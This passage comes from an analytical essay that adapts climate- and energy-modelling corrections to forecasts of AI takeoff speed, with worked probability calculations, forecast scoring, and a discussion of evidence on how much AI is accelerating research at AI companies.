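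Combining lines of evidence gives the more precise ones more weight. Suppose a set of models gives 4.0°C with a standard deviation of 1.2, and independent evidence gives 2.8°C with a standard deviation of 0.6. Weighting each by 1 divided by the squared standard deviation gives

(4.0/1.44 + 2.8/0.36)/(1/1.44 + 1/0.36) = 3.0°C

with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the two share an error, the true uncertainty is larger.

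In November 2026, the AI Futures Project constrained its model by keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate of AI's current effect on research speed. Following climate practice, it could weight the runs instead of discarding any, since the estimate is uncertain. The project's best estimate was a speedup of 1.7 times, with a range of 1.2 to 2.4. If that is a 90% range and the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, a run showing a speedup of 1.4 would get about 65% as much weight as one showing 1.7, and a run showing 1.1 would get about 12%.

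The arithmetic of climate modelling carries over to AI takeoff models better than the evidence does. Climate modellers can test the physical response that will determine future temperatures against more than a century of warming, whereas most of the record of AI progress comes from years when people did nearly all the research.

### Correcting a whole literature

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, asked how the published estimates would change if they included what experts think they should. They gathered 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and recorded 31 features of each, such as the discount rate and whether the model had tipping points. The mean was $132 a tonne and the median $39. Most studies had added one or two missing processes to a simple model, so few estimates included many of them at once.

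They also surveyed the 176 people who had written the studies, 48 of whom gave complete answers. Each respondent estimated the average cost in the literature, gave a best estimate of the true cost, and divided the difference among its causes. On average, respondents estimated the literature average at $60 and the true cost at $142.

| Cause of the difference | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|
| Processes and values missing from the models' structure, such as tipping points and lasting harm to growth | +56 |
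| Errors in the damage function | +16 |
| Discounting the future too heavily | +13 |
| Other | +2 |
| Too little technical progress, adaptation and learning | −8 |

The rounded entries add up to $79, slightly less than the $82 difference.

For the final step, Moore and colleagues trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict an estimate from its features. They then gave it the mix of features that experts preferred. The survey implied a 69% probability that a good model includes improved Earth-system science, while only 23% of published estimates included it. Experts also preferred a discount rate of about 2.3%, compared with 3.4% in the literature. The corrected distribution had a mean of $283, a median of $185, and a 5th to 95th percentile range of $32 to $874.

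The corrected mean is twice the experts' own best estimate. Much of the gap arises because the experts thought the literature's average was $60 when it was $132. The proportional corrections were similar, with the experts multiplying their figure for the average by 2.4 and the random forest multiplying the actual average by 2.1. People who misremember the average may still have a sensible view of how much it needs correcting.

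The method has two other weaknesses. People who publish model improvements may be inclined to think such improvements matter. The random forest also cannot learn the effect of combining processes that nobody has combined. When Moore and colleagues replaced it with a regression that used the same survey, the mean rose to $633, so the choice of statistical method changed the estimate about as much as the whole correction did.

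Other assumptions in climate models sometimes mattered more than omitted processes. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* started with the 2016 version of DICE, which gave $44 a tonne. Updating the climate science, the economic scenarios and the discounting, with a near-term rate of 3%, raised the estimate to $59, and new damage functions raised it to $80. Lowering the near-term discount rate further, to 2%, made the largest single contribution to the final estimate. The compute requirement has a similarly large effect on the results of the Full Takeoff Model.

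Takeoff forecasters cannot reweight their literature this way, because they have a handful of models instead of 147 studies, but they could still use the survey. Someone could ask the people who built the main models how long takeoff lasts in the typical published run, how long they expect it to last in reality, and how much each missing process lengthens or shortens it. These adjustments have to add up to the difference between the two durations, so a respondent who counted slow adoption twice would notice that the total was wrong.

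### Expansion limits and hurdle rates

The frictions in energy models are more like those of a takeoff. Many energy models search for the cheapest combination of power plants, fuels and vehicles over several decades. Without frictions, such a model may switch the whole economy to a new technology as soon as it is slightly cheaper than the old one. Modellers prevent this in two ways.

An expansion limit caps how fast a technology can grow:

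capacity this year ≤ (1 + g) × capacity last year + s

Here g is the maximum annual growth rate and s is a small annual allowance that lets a new technology start from nothing. If a country has 10 gigawatts of one kind of power plant, g is 30% and s is one gigawatt a year, the country can have at most about 180 gigawatts after ten years, however cheap the plants become.

A hurdle rate is a discount rate that modellers raise to account for frictions the model omits. Suppose an efficient heating system costs $1,000 more than an ordinary one and saves $150 a year for 15 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra cost is equivalent to $96 a year, so the model's households buy the efficient system. At 20%, it is equivalent to $214 a year, so they do not. The higher rate can represent the trouble of arranging the work, doubts about the savings, or the fact that a landlord would pay for the system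 while the tenant kept the savings.

Some evidence supports high discount rates. The economist Jerry Hausman found in 1979 that Americans who bought air conditioners behaved as if they discounted future savings at about 20% a year. But modellers often choose the discount rate, or the growth limit, because it makes the model match past sales or removes a result that looks absurd. A rate or limit fitted this way combines several causes, and a policy may change only one of them. Better labels, for example, would reduce buyers' doubts about the savings but wouldn't help tenants whose landlords choose the appliances. Growth limits can also be too tight, which is partly why many published scenarios had far too little solar power.

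An expansion limit carries over to the supply of chips, but not to software, which isn't made in factories. The chip industry's history can suggest a value for g. Suppose effective compute must rise 10,000-fold, software efficiency triples every year, and the largest training run grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, the increase takes about four years. If factories could only double the stock each year, it would take about five. A strict cap leaves out how much buyers would pay to exceed it, whereas GATE's adjustment cost takes this into account.

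Hurdle rates are suited to modelling the spread of AI through the economy, where firms face the same trouble and doubts as households do. But they would hardly slow a modelled takeoff inside an AI company. An investment that returns $150 on $100 after a year is worthwhile at any hurdle rate below 50%, and a developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion would probably expect a much higher return.

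### Common inputs and one-sided omissions

Climate economists can often find out why their models disagree by running them on the same inputs. A US government working group gave DICE and two other models, FUND and PAGE, the same emissions, population, economic output and range of climate sensitivity. Nordhaus reports that, at a discount rate of 3%, FUND put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $22, DICE at $40 and PAGE at $74. Because the main inputs were the same, most of this threefold spread must come from the models' equations. One difference, according to a comparison by the US National Academies, is that PAGE has a separate category of damage for abrupt changes and catastrophes.

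AI takeoff modelling has no established set of shared scenarios. The AI Futures Project's comparison of dates left each model with its own settings. Modellers could run the Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model with the same compute projection, rate of software progress and pair of milestones. This would show how much of the models' disagreement comes from their inputs, and it needs less new evidence than any of the other climate modelling practices.

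The corrections used in climate modelling also depend on omissions that mostly bias estimates in the same direction. In the survey by Moore and colleagues, 83% of respondents thought the literature underestimated the social cost of carbon and only 9% thought it overestimated it. A takeoff model may leave out both a training delay, which would slow takeoff, and AI's contribution to chip design, which would speed it up. Unless a forecaster has reason to think one effect is stronger, widening the range, as the IPCC did, is a better correction than a markup.

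## One forecast carried through every correction

Forecasters usually need several of these corrections at once. The example here is a forecast of the probability that a takeoff lasts three years or less. It starts from the Full Takeoff Model's Monte Carlo results for the general economy. Every other number is illustrative, including the two that match adjustments Davidson made by judgement.

### The starting probability

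Open Philanthropy published percentiles of takeoff length, not the whole curve. Half of the takeoffs last less than 2.9 years and 80% last less than 7.6, so the share that last three years or less has to come from interpolation. If takeoff lengths follow a lognormal curve between each pair of percentiles, three years lies

0.842 × (ln 3 − ln 2.9)/(ln 7.6 − ln 2.9) = 0.030

standard deviations above the median, where 0.842 is the distance from the median to the 80th percentile of a normal distribution. A normal distribution has 51.2% of its probability below that point. In what follows, F(T) is the model's probability that takeoff lasts T years or less, so F(3) is 51.2%.

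The interpolated curve has a mean of about 5.0 years, close to the 5.1 years in *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page on the model's website. Linear interpolation would lower the results that follow by up to two points, so the decimals are there only to help readers follow the arithmetic.

The forecaster also has to decide exactly what to forecast before making any corrections. For tasks in software and hardware research, the same model gives only a 33% chance that takeoff lasts three years or less. All these probabilities assume full automation before 2100, which happens in 89% of the runs.

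### Three corrections in sequence

The first correction multiplies the length of every takeoff by 1.3 to allow for lags. The second adds a 25% chance of a deliberate two-year slowdown. The third uses linear pooling to give 20% weight to a reference class in which 5% of cases took three years or less.

| Step | Working | Chance of three years or less |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | F(3) | 51.2% |
| Stretch of 1.3 | F(3/1.3) = F(2.31) | 41.4% |
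| Chance of a slowdown | 0.75 × 41.4% + 0.25 × F(1/1.3) | 33.4% |
| Reference class | 0.8 × 33.4% + 0.2 × 5% | 27.7% |

In the slowdown branch, the halt uses up two of the three years. The stretched takeoff has to fit into the remaining year, so the unstretched takeoff in the model must last less than 0.77 years, which has a probability of 9.3%.

Each correction removes a little less than a fifth of the remaining probability, but together they cut the forecast from 51% to 28%.

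The starting distribution matters more than any one of these steps. Open Philanthropy's run with a lower compute requirement gives a 72% chance of three years or less. The same three corrections reduce that to 43%.

### A delay in place of the stretch

A one-year fixed delay lowers the first figure to F(2), or 36%, instead of 41%. The slowdown branch then contributes nothing, because the delay and the halt take up all three years, and the final forecast is 23% instead of 28%.

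The next table makes the same comparison for other lengths of takeoff.

| Takeoff lasts at most | Model alone | Stretch of 1.3 | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 years | 36% | 27% | 15% |
| 3 years | 51% | 41% | 36% |
| 5 years | 68% | 60% | 61% |
| 10 years | 86% | 80% | 84% |

The stretch gives almost twice the probability of a two-year takeoff that the delay gives. The two agree at about 4.3 years, and beyond that the stretch is the stronger correction, though by only four percentage points at ten years. Someone who mainly worries about very fast takeoffs therefore has more reason to work out whether friction stretches or delays takeoff than someone planning for a decade-long one.

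### The size of the stretch

Davidson's reasons for his adjustment included lags in training and deploying AI. A forecaster who uses his 30% might also want to include Forethought's 20% for retraining.

Multiplying Davidson's 1.3 by Forethought's 1.2 would count training time twice. The resulting stretch of 1.56 would lower F(3) to 35% instead of 41%. If training alone accounts for a factor of 1.2, only 1.3/1.2, or about 1.08, is left for everything else Davidson meant to cover. A forecaster who thinks 8% is too little for slow deployment and data has a reason to raise the 1.3. Forethought's 20% also applies to the period after AI takes over AI research, so it's weak evidence about the years before that.

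### The order of the corrections

The order of the corrections changes the forecast. If the forecaster adds the two-year slowdown first and then stretches the total, the halt grows to 2.6 years. This lowers the chance of finishing in time in the slowdown branch from 9% to 1%, and the forecast before pooling from 33% to 31%. A government that orders a two-year halt will not extend it just because firms are slow to adopt AI, so the stretch should come first.

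The example follows this order:

1. Fix the question and the starting distribution.
2. Remove any friction that the model's parameters already reflect.
3. Apply stretch factors and delays, along with any accelerants.
4. Add scenarios for events such as slowdowns.
5. Pool the result with the reference class.

Pooling comes last because the reference class already includes the delays of past cases, and stretching the pooled forecast would count them twice. In this example, that error could lower the forecast by at most one percentage point, because the class contributes only 0.2 × 5%. The error would be larger with a heavier weight or a higher base rate.

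### How long a slowdown lasts

The two-year slowdown is the least certain number in the example. Anthropic's current delay of at least six weeks is much shorter, but the company is also reassigning staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from its training and inference teams, and is now moving more than 100 others. Those moves could slow its research after the delay ends, and a forecaster who entered only the delay would miss that effect.

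A long halt may also delay takeoff by less than the halt's length, because companies can keep buying chips during it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, from an automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. Halving research compute throughout therefore lengthens the takeoff to only about 22 months.

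If a two-year halt begins at the start of Gan's takeoff, the takeoff finishes at about month 30, a delay of just over a year. By the time research resumes, the companies have 16 times as much compute and work four times as fast. If the halt begins at month 15 instead, the delay is nearly 22 months, because only three months of work remain to speed up. A halt that also covered chip purchases would remove most of this speedup. Gan presents these settings as a scenario rather than as estimates.

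The next table changes only the length of the delay in the slowdown branch.

| Delay caused by the slowdown | Chance of three years or less in that branch | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 40% | 34% |
| One year | 27% | 31% |
| Two years | 9% | 28% |
| Three years or more | 0% | 26% |

Beyond two years, the exact length of the takeoff hardly matters for this question. Gan's model also includes a rule that would hold all companies to the pace that is best for them as a group, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. Adding a delay of that size to the branch lowers the forecast by only two points. The delay would matter much more for a question about takeoffs of up to ten years.

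### What the reference class already contains

The 5% base rate is invented, but Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy mentions a reference class that might support a low figure. In chess, Go and checkers, AI took decades to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Davidson gave several reasons why a general takeoff could be faster. Older AI methods improved more slowly, investment grew more slowly, and AI did not help to develop itself. The range of ability among paid professionals, which matters for automating work, is also narrower than the range from amateurs to champions.

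After three slow cases and no fast ones, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next case is fast, not 5%. A forecaster would need 18 slow cases in a row to reach 5%. With a base rate of 20%, the final forecast would be 31%.

The 20% weight should also fall if the forecaster chose it partly because the model left out lags and pauses, since the stretch and the slowdown now cover both. If half the weight was for those reasons, the remaining 10% gives 0.9 × 33.4% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 30.5%, so double counting had lowered the forecast by about three points. Applying the full 20% weight to the uncorrected model gives 42%, which would be a reasonable forecast from someone who had made no other correction.

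The forecast can also count the slowdown from government halts twice if the reference class includes nuclear power, which was itself slowed by such halts. A class made up only of games avoids this problem, since chess programs were held back by slow research but not by governments.

### Adding an accelerant

The corrections so far all lower the probability, but Davidson's allowance for a sudden jump raises it by adding about ten points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. If those points come proportionally from all the takeoffs that last longer than a year after the stretch, about 3.5 of them come from takeoffs of one to three years, which were already included in the chance of three years or less. That chance therefore rises by only about 6.5 points, from 41.4% to 47.8%.

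In the slowdown branch, all ten points count. A takeoff that would have lasted less than a year still finishes within three years after a two-year halt, so the chance in that branch rises from 9.3% to 19.3%. The later steps are

0.75 × 47.8% + 0.25 × 19.3% = 40.7%

0.8 × 40.7% + 0.2 × 5% = 33.6%

The accelerant restores about six, or a quarter, of the 23.5 points that the frictions removed. Adding ten points to the final 28% would have given 38% and overstated the accelerant's effect.

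Accelerants can be counted twice, just as frictions can. To account for AI's help with chip production, Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, adjusts the project's model by drawing a maximum takeoff length for each run, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Applying these limits here would guarantee a takeoff of two years or less in a quarter of the runs and raise the forecast from 34% to 50%, cancelling nearly all of the frictions' effect. But most of that increase would be unjustified, because the Full Takeoff Model already lets AI speed up hardware research. His limits also cover a different period, from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts.

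### A record sheet

Writing down each correction in the same form makes double counting easier for both the forecaster and critics to find. The sheet below is filled in for this example. Its last column shows how much including each item changes the final 34%, found by removing the item and recalculating. This is better than recording the change at each step, which depends on the order in which the corrections are applied.

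The sheet should also list items the forecaster considered and left out. One is Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Gangwar (2026) describes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. If the wait slowed growth by 5%, it would lower the forecast by about one point. Another is Halstead's 25% chance that unknown sequential steps keep a takeoff from finishing in less than six months. That would matter for a question about six months, but it has no effect on one about three years.

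The answer to "Already in the parameters?" is sometimes partly yes and partly no. Halstead thinks that AI's weak judgement and imperfect alignment may delay the arrival of an automated coder. Both have limited the coding speedup so far, so its trend should already reflect them. But if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, the trend could slow later. The entry for such a friction should list its present strength as included and any future increase as not included.

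| Item | Form | Size | Evidence | Already in the parameters? | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow deployment, moving workers, gathering data | Stretch factor | 1.3 | Davidson's judgement | Only lags of under a year | −7 points |
| Deliberate slowdown | Scenario | 25% chance of two years | Invented; company pauses in 2026 lasted weeks | No | −6 points |
| Frictions nobody has listed | Reference class | 5% base rate, 20% weight | Invented | Depends on what the weight is for | −7 points |
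| Sudden jump in capabilities | Probability moved to takeoffs under a year | Ten points | Davidson's judgement | No | +6 points |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Delay inside the loop | 14 days per generation | Anthropic's trial rule | Partly, if the stretch covers routine testing | Left out: about −1 point |
| Unknown steps in sequence | Minimum length | Six months, in a quarter of runs | Halstead's judgement | Unclear | None |
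| AI's help with chip production | Maximum length | Two, five or ten years, or none | Halstead's judgement | Mostly | Left out: +17 points |

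## Checking a corrected forecast against events

The forecast chance of a takeoff finishing within three years of its start is 51% before the corrections and 34% after. Both figures will be hard to check for a long time, because even if a takeoff starts today, nobody can score them until it ends or three years pass. To find out sooner whether the corrections helped, a forecaster has to make smaller predictions along the way, each with and without the corrections.

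### Scoring both versions

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research credits Anthropic for predicting very powerful AI by early 2027, but asks for more precise predictions, including about what would happen before then. A checkable prediction specifies which quantity will be measured, when and by whom.

Two common scores compare a forecast probability with the outcome. If p is the forecast probability of an event, the Brier score is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The log score is −ln of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The probabilities and outcomes below are invented.

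| Prediction for the coming year | Raw | Corrected | Happened? | Brier, raw | Brier, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a stated benchmark score | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Software efficiency triples | 70% | 55% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Half of a company's researchers use its new system within three months | 75% | 40% | No | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| The next large training run ends by September | 70% | 45% | No | 0.49 | 0.20 |
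| AI triples the pace of research | 40% | 20% | No | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The raw forecast scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. The corrected forecast scored better than the raw one overall but worse on the first two predictions, which concern technical progress. Its delays seem to have improved the forecast, but its general slowdown of technology may have made it worse.

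The average log score is 0.74 for the uncorrected forecast and 0.49 for the corrected one, where lower is better. Across the five predictions the difference adds up to 1.24, so the corrected forecast gave these outcomes about 3.5 times as much probability (e^1.24). If the outcomes are independent, someone who had thought the two versions equally good would now put 78% on the corrected one. But a single bad year for chip deliveries could have caused all three failures, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation implies.

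The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speedup that the team inferred three months later. If the inference is right, that prediction gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1, and a log score of at least 3.2, on a scale with no upper limit.

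The forecaster should also save the original forecast and each corrected version. Anthropic's delay to its next model will probably make some dated predictions fail. Those predictions would be void in a version that allows for lags but assumes no deliberate slowdown, and should be scored in a version that includes a slowdown branch.

The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* already provides one real pair of forecasts to compare. According to a post copied on Longterm Wiki, the forecasting company FutureSearch, which worked on it, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, largely for practical reasons such as companies putting commercial success ahead of the race to AGI. Intermediate predictions can test such a pair only where the two forecasts disagree. Epoch AI points out in its review of forecasts for 2025 that some people expect AI to arrive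 late because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it, so a high benchmark score would not count against their view.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions that two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, could grade them. They estimated a pace for each measurable prediction about 2025, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

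| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October |
| Computing power | | Mostly on pace |
| AI's speedup of software research | | Well behind |

Averaging the 15 predictions directly put progress at a mean of 75% and a median of 84% of the forecast pace. Averaging within categories first, then across them, gave 58% to 66%. The graders settled on about 65% because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they thought was a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than capabilities. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found events only about a month behind the forecast at the end of September 2025, six months after publication, which is a pace of roughly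 83%.

The grade for time horizons depended on the comparison. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error. The speedup of software research got a grade of 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one author said this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Progress had looked slow partly because the scenario's starting point was too high.

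Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the 65% to correct the forecast. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, and dividing the time from April 2025 to its start and end by 0.65 moved it to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Readings from inside the companies

The speedup from AI was the hardest item to grade, and researchers have since tried to measure it directly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. A company's speedup is smaller than an engineer's because engineering is only part of research labour, research also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms produce only part of AI progress.

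Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

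METR's November estimate of a doubled pace covers all causes. AI's 80% share of the acceleration would, by itself, make the pace about 1.7 times as fast. METR's best guess is therefore also below a doubling caused by AI alone, though its range does not rule one out.

The doubling is uncertain. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Outsiders cannot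 settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive also has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the acceleration. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, and Tadepalli's own estimate is under half.

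| Reading | Total speedup | Share due to AI | AI-driven speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's best guess | 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| With other companies' models | 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| Tadepalli's share | 2 | Under 50% | Under 1.4 |

The right share depends on the question. If Anthropic bought more compute because of AI's help, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But a forecast that assumes a fixed stock of chips should leave that part out.

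### Different causes of the same gap

Suppose a takeoff model predicts that AI capability will double three times a year, and after one year it has doubled only twice. The table shows four explanations that fit this result exactly, with the total number of doublings each one predicts.

| Explanation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as published | 3 | 6 | 9 |
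| Friction: a one-off delay of four months | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong parameter: growth is a third slower | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong structure: progress slows towards a limit | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Wrong structure: AI's help starts small and grows | 2 | 6 | 12 |

A forecaster who sees only the first year cannot tell whether to expect three doublings or 12 by the third year. Precise monthly data would help, but real measurements are noisy. When Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated, the best fit on three measures was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Several accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which might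 have been the start of a faster trend or one good model trained with an unusual amount of compute.

Detailed data from inside a company can be just as ambiguous. METR (2026) considered how researchers' code output could have risen eightfold. If researchers need code and other work in nearly fixed proportions, AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast, because they would spend the time saved on other work. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, a much smaller speedup could explain the rise, because researchers would shift their time towards coding.

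Suppose researchers originally spent half their time on code. An elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5 then gives nearly the same gain today as one of 2, but a very different future.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of coding needed for eight times the code | 23 | 4.8 |
| Share of time now spent on code | 17% | 83% |
| Rise in researchers' total output | 2.7 times | 2.9 times |
| Total output if coding became instant | 4 times at most | No limit |

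A forecaster who knew only code output and total output could not tell whether research was close to a limit. A simple record of how researchers spend their time would show whether it was.

### What to measure next

How the gap changes over time is the most useful evidence for choosing among the four explanations. Under a one-off delay, reality stays the same number of doublings behind the model, whereas under slower growth it falls further behind every year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on ordinary internal tasks at AI companies is a third to a half of its horizon on METR's tasks, and reports no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. With a four-month doubling time, that is a steady lag of four to six months, which fits a one-off delay. Naam's data from OpenAI, where the internal horizon grew much more slowly than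 the benchmark trend, suggest a widening gap, which fits a stretch factor. The Redwood Research piece also warns that the choice of tasks matters a great deal. Its author had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be four times METR's figure, but they were about 20 times.

Comparing the date when AI systems reach a capability with the date when research speeds up can show whether a forecast left out a friction or used a wrong parameter. If the systems reach the capability on the predicted date but research speeds up late, the delay comes from adoption, queues or testing. If the systems arrive late, slow adoption cannot be the whole explanation. Companies could record both dates for each kind of research task.

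One test of Tadepalli's claim about compute for experiments is to compare the progress of two companies with similar AI, only one of which is expanding its research compute quickly. A law that capped research compute would provide a stronger test.

Surveys of staff cannot replace these measurements. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

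### When last year's correction stops working

The grade for 2025 shows how quickly a fitted correction can go out of date. At 65% of the scenario's pace, November 2026 should have looked like April 2026 in *AI 2027*. But when Lifland and colleagues compared the scenario with METR's estimate of AI's contribution to research, the estimate was five months ahead, at the level the scenario gives for about April 2027. The corrected forecast was therefore a year behind on this measure. Part of the difference comes from comparing one measure with an average of several, and the difference would shrink if Tadepalli is right about the cause of the speedup.

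The 65% came from a year when people did nearly all the research. It measured how fast they worked, how fast compute grew and how accurately both had been forecast, and it contained almost no information about how much AI speeds up AI research. Once that effect becomes strong, the mix of frictions changes. A forecaster can prepare by deciding in advance when to re-estimate every correction, for example once independent evaluators estimate that AI is making research more than 1.5 times as fast.

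Revisions should also be smaller than the full gap between the forecast and the graded pace. A pace of 65% implies a stretch factor of 1.54. Suppose a forecaster started with Davidson's 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, and put the error in the graded pace at 0.3. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard deviation gives a stretch of 1.37. Adopting 1.54 would treat one year's grade as exact, when the same 15 predictions could give a pace anywhere from 58% to 84%. Zvi thinks many forecasters erred in November by waiting for METR's report to make changes that earlier evidence already justified, then reacting too strongly to the exact points on one graph.

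As with *GATE*'s settings, the safest way to avoid tuning a forecast to get a particular headline result is to use each measurement to change only the number it measures. Adoption records can change the adoption delay, and data on experiment queues can change the stretch for scarce compute, but neither justifies changing the reference-class weight.

A forecaster can also fit the revised corrections to half of the past predictions and score them on the rest. The AI Futures Project used METR's speedup to filter its model's runs, so the filtered model's agreement with that speedup is not evidence for the model. Only its predictions about other things or later dates can test it. New measurements may soon help. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of its pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi's *AI #197* reports that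 OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Perplexity leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, so a forecaster should use it to check only predictions about the main training run.
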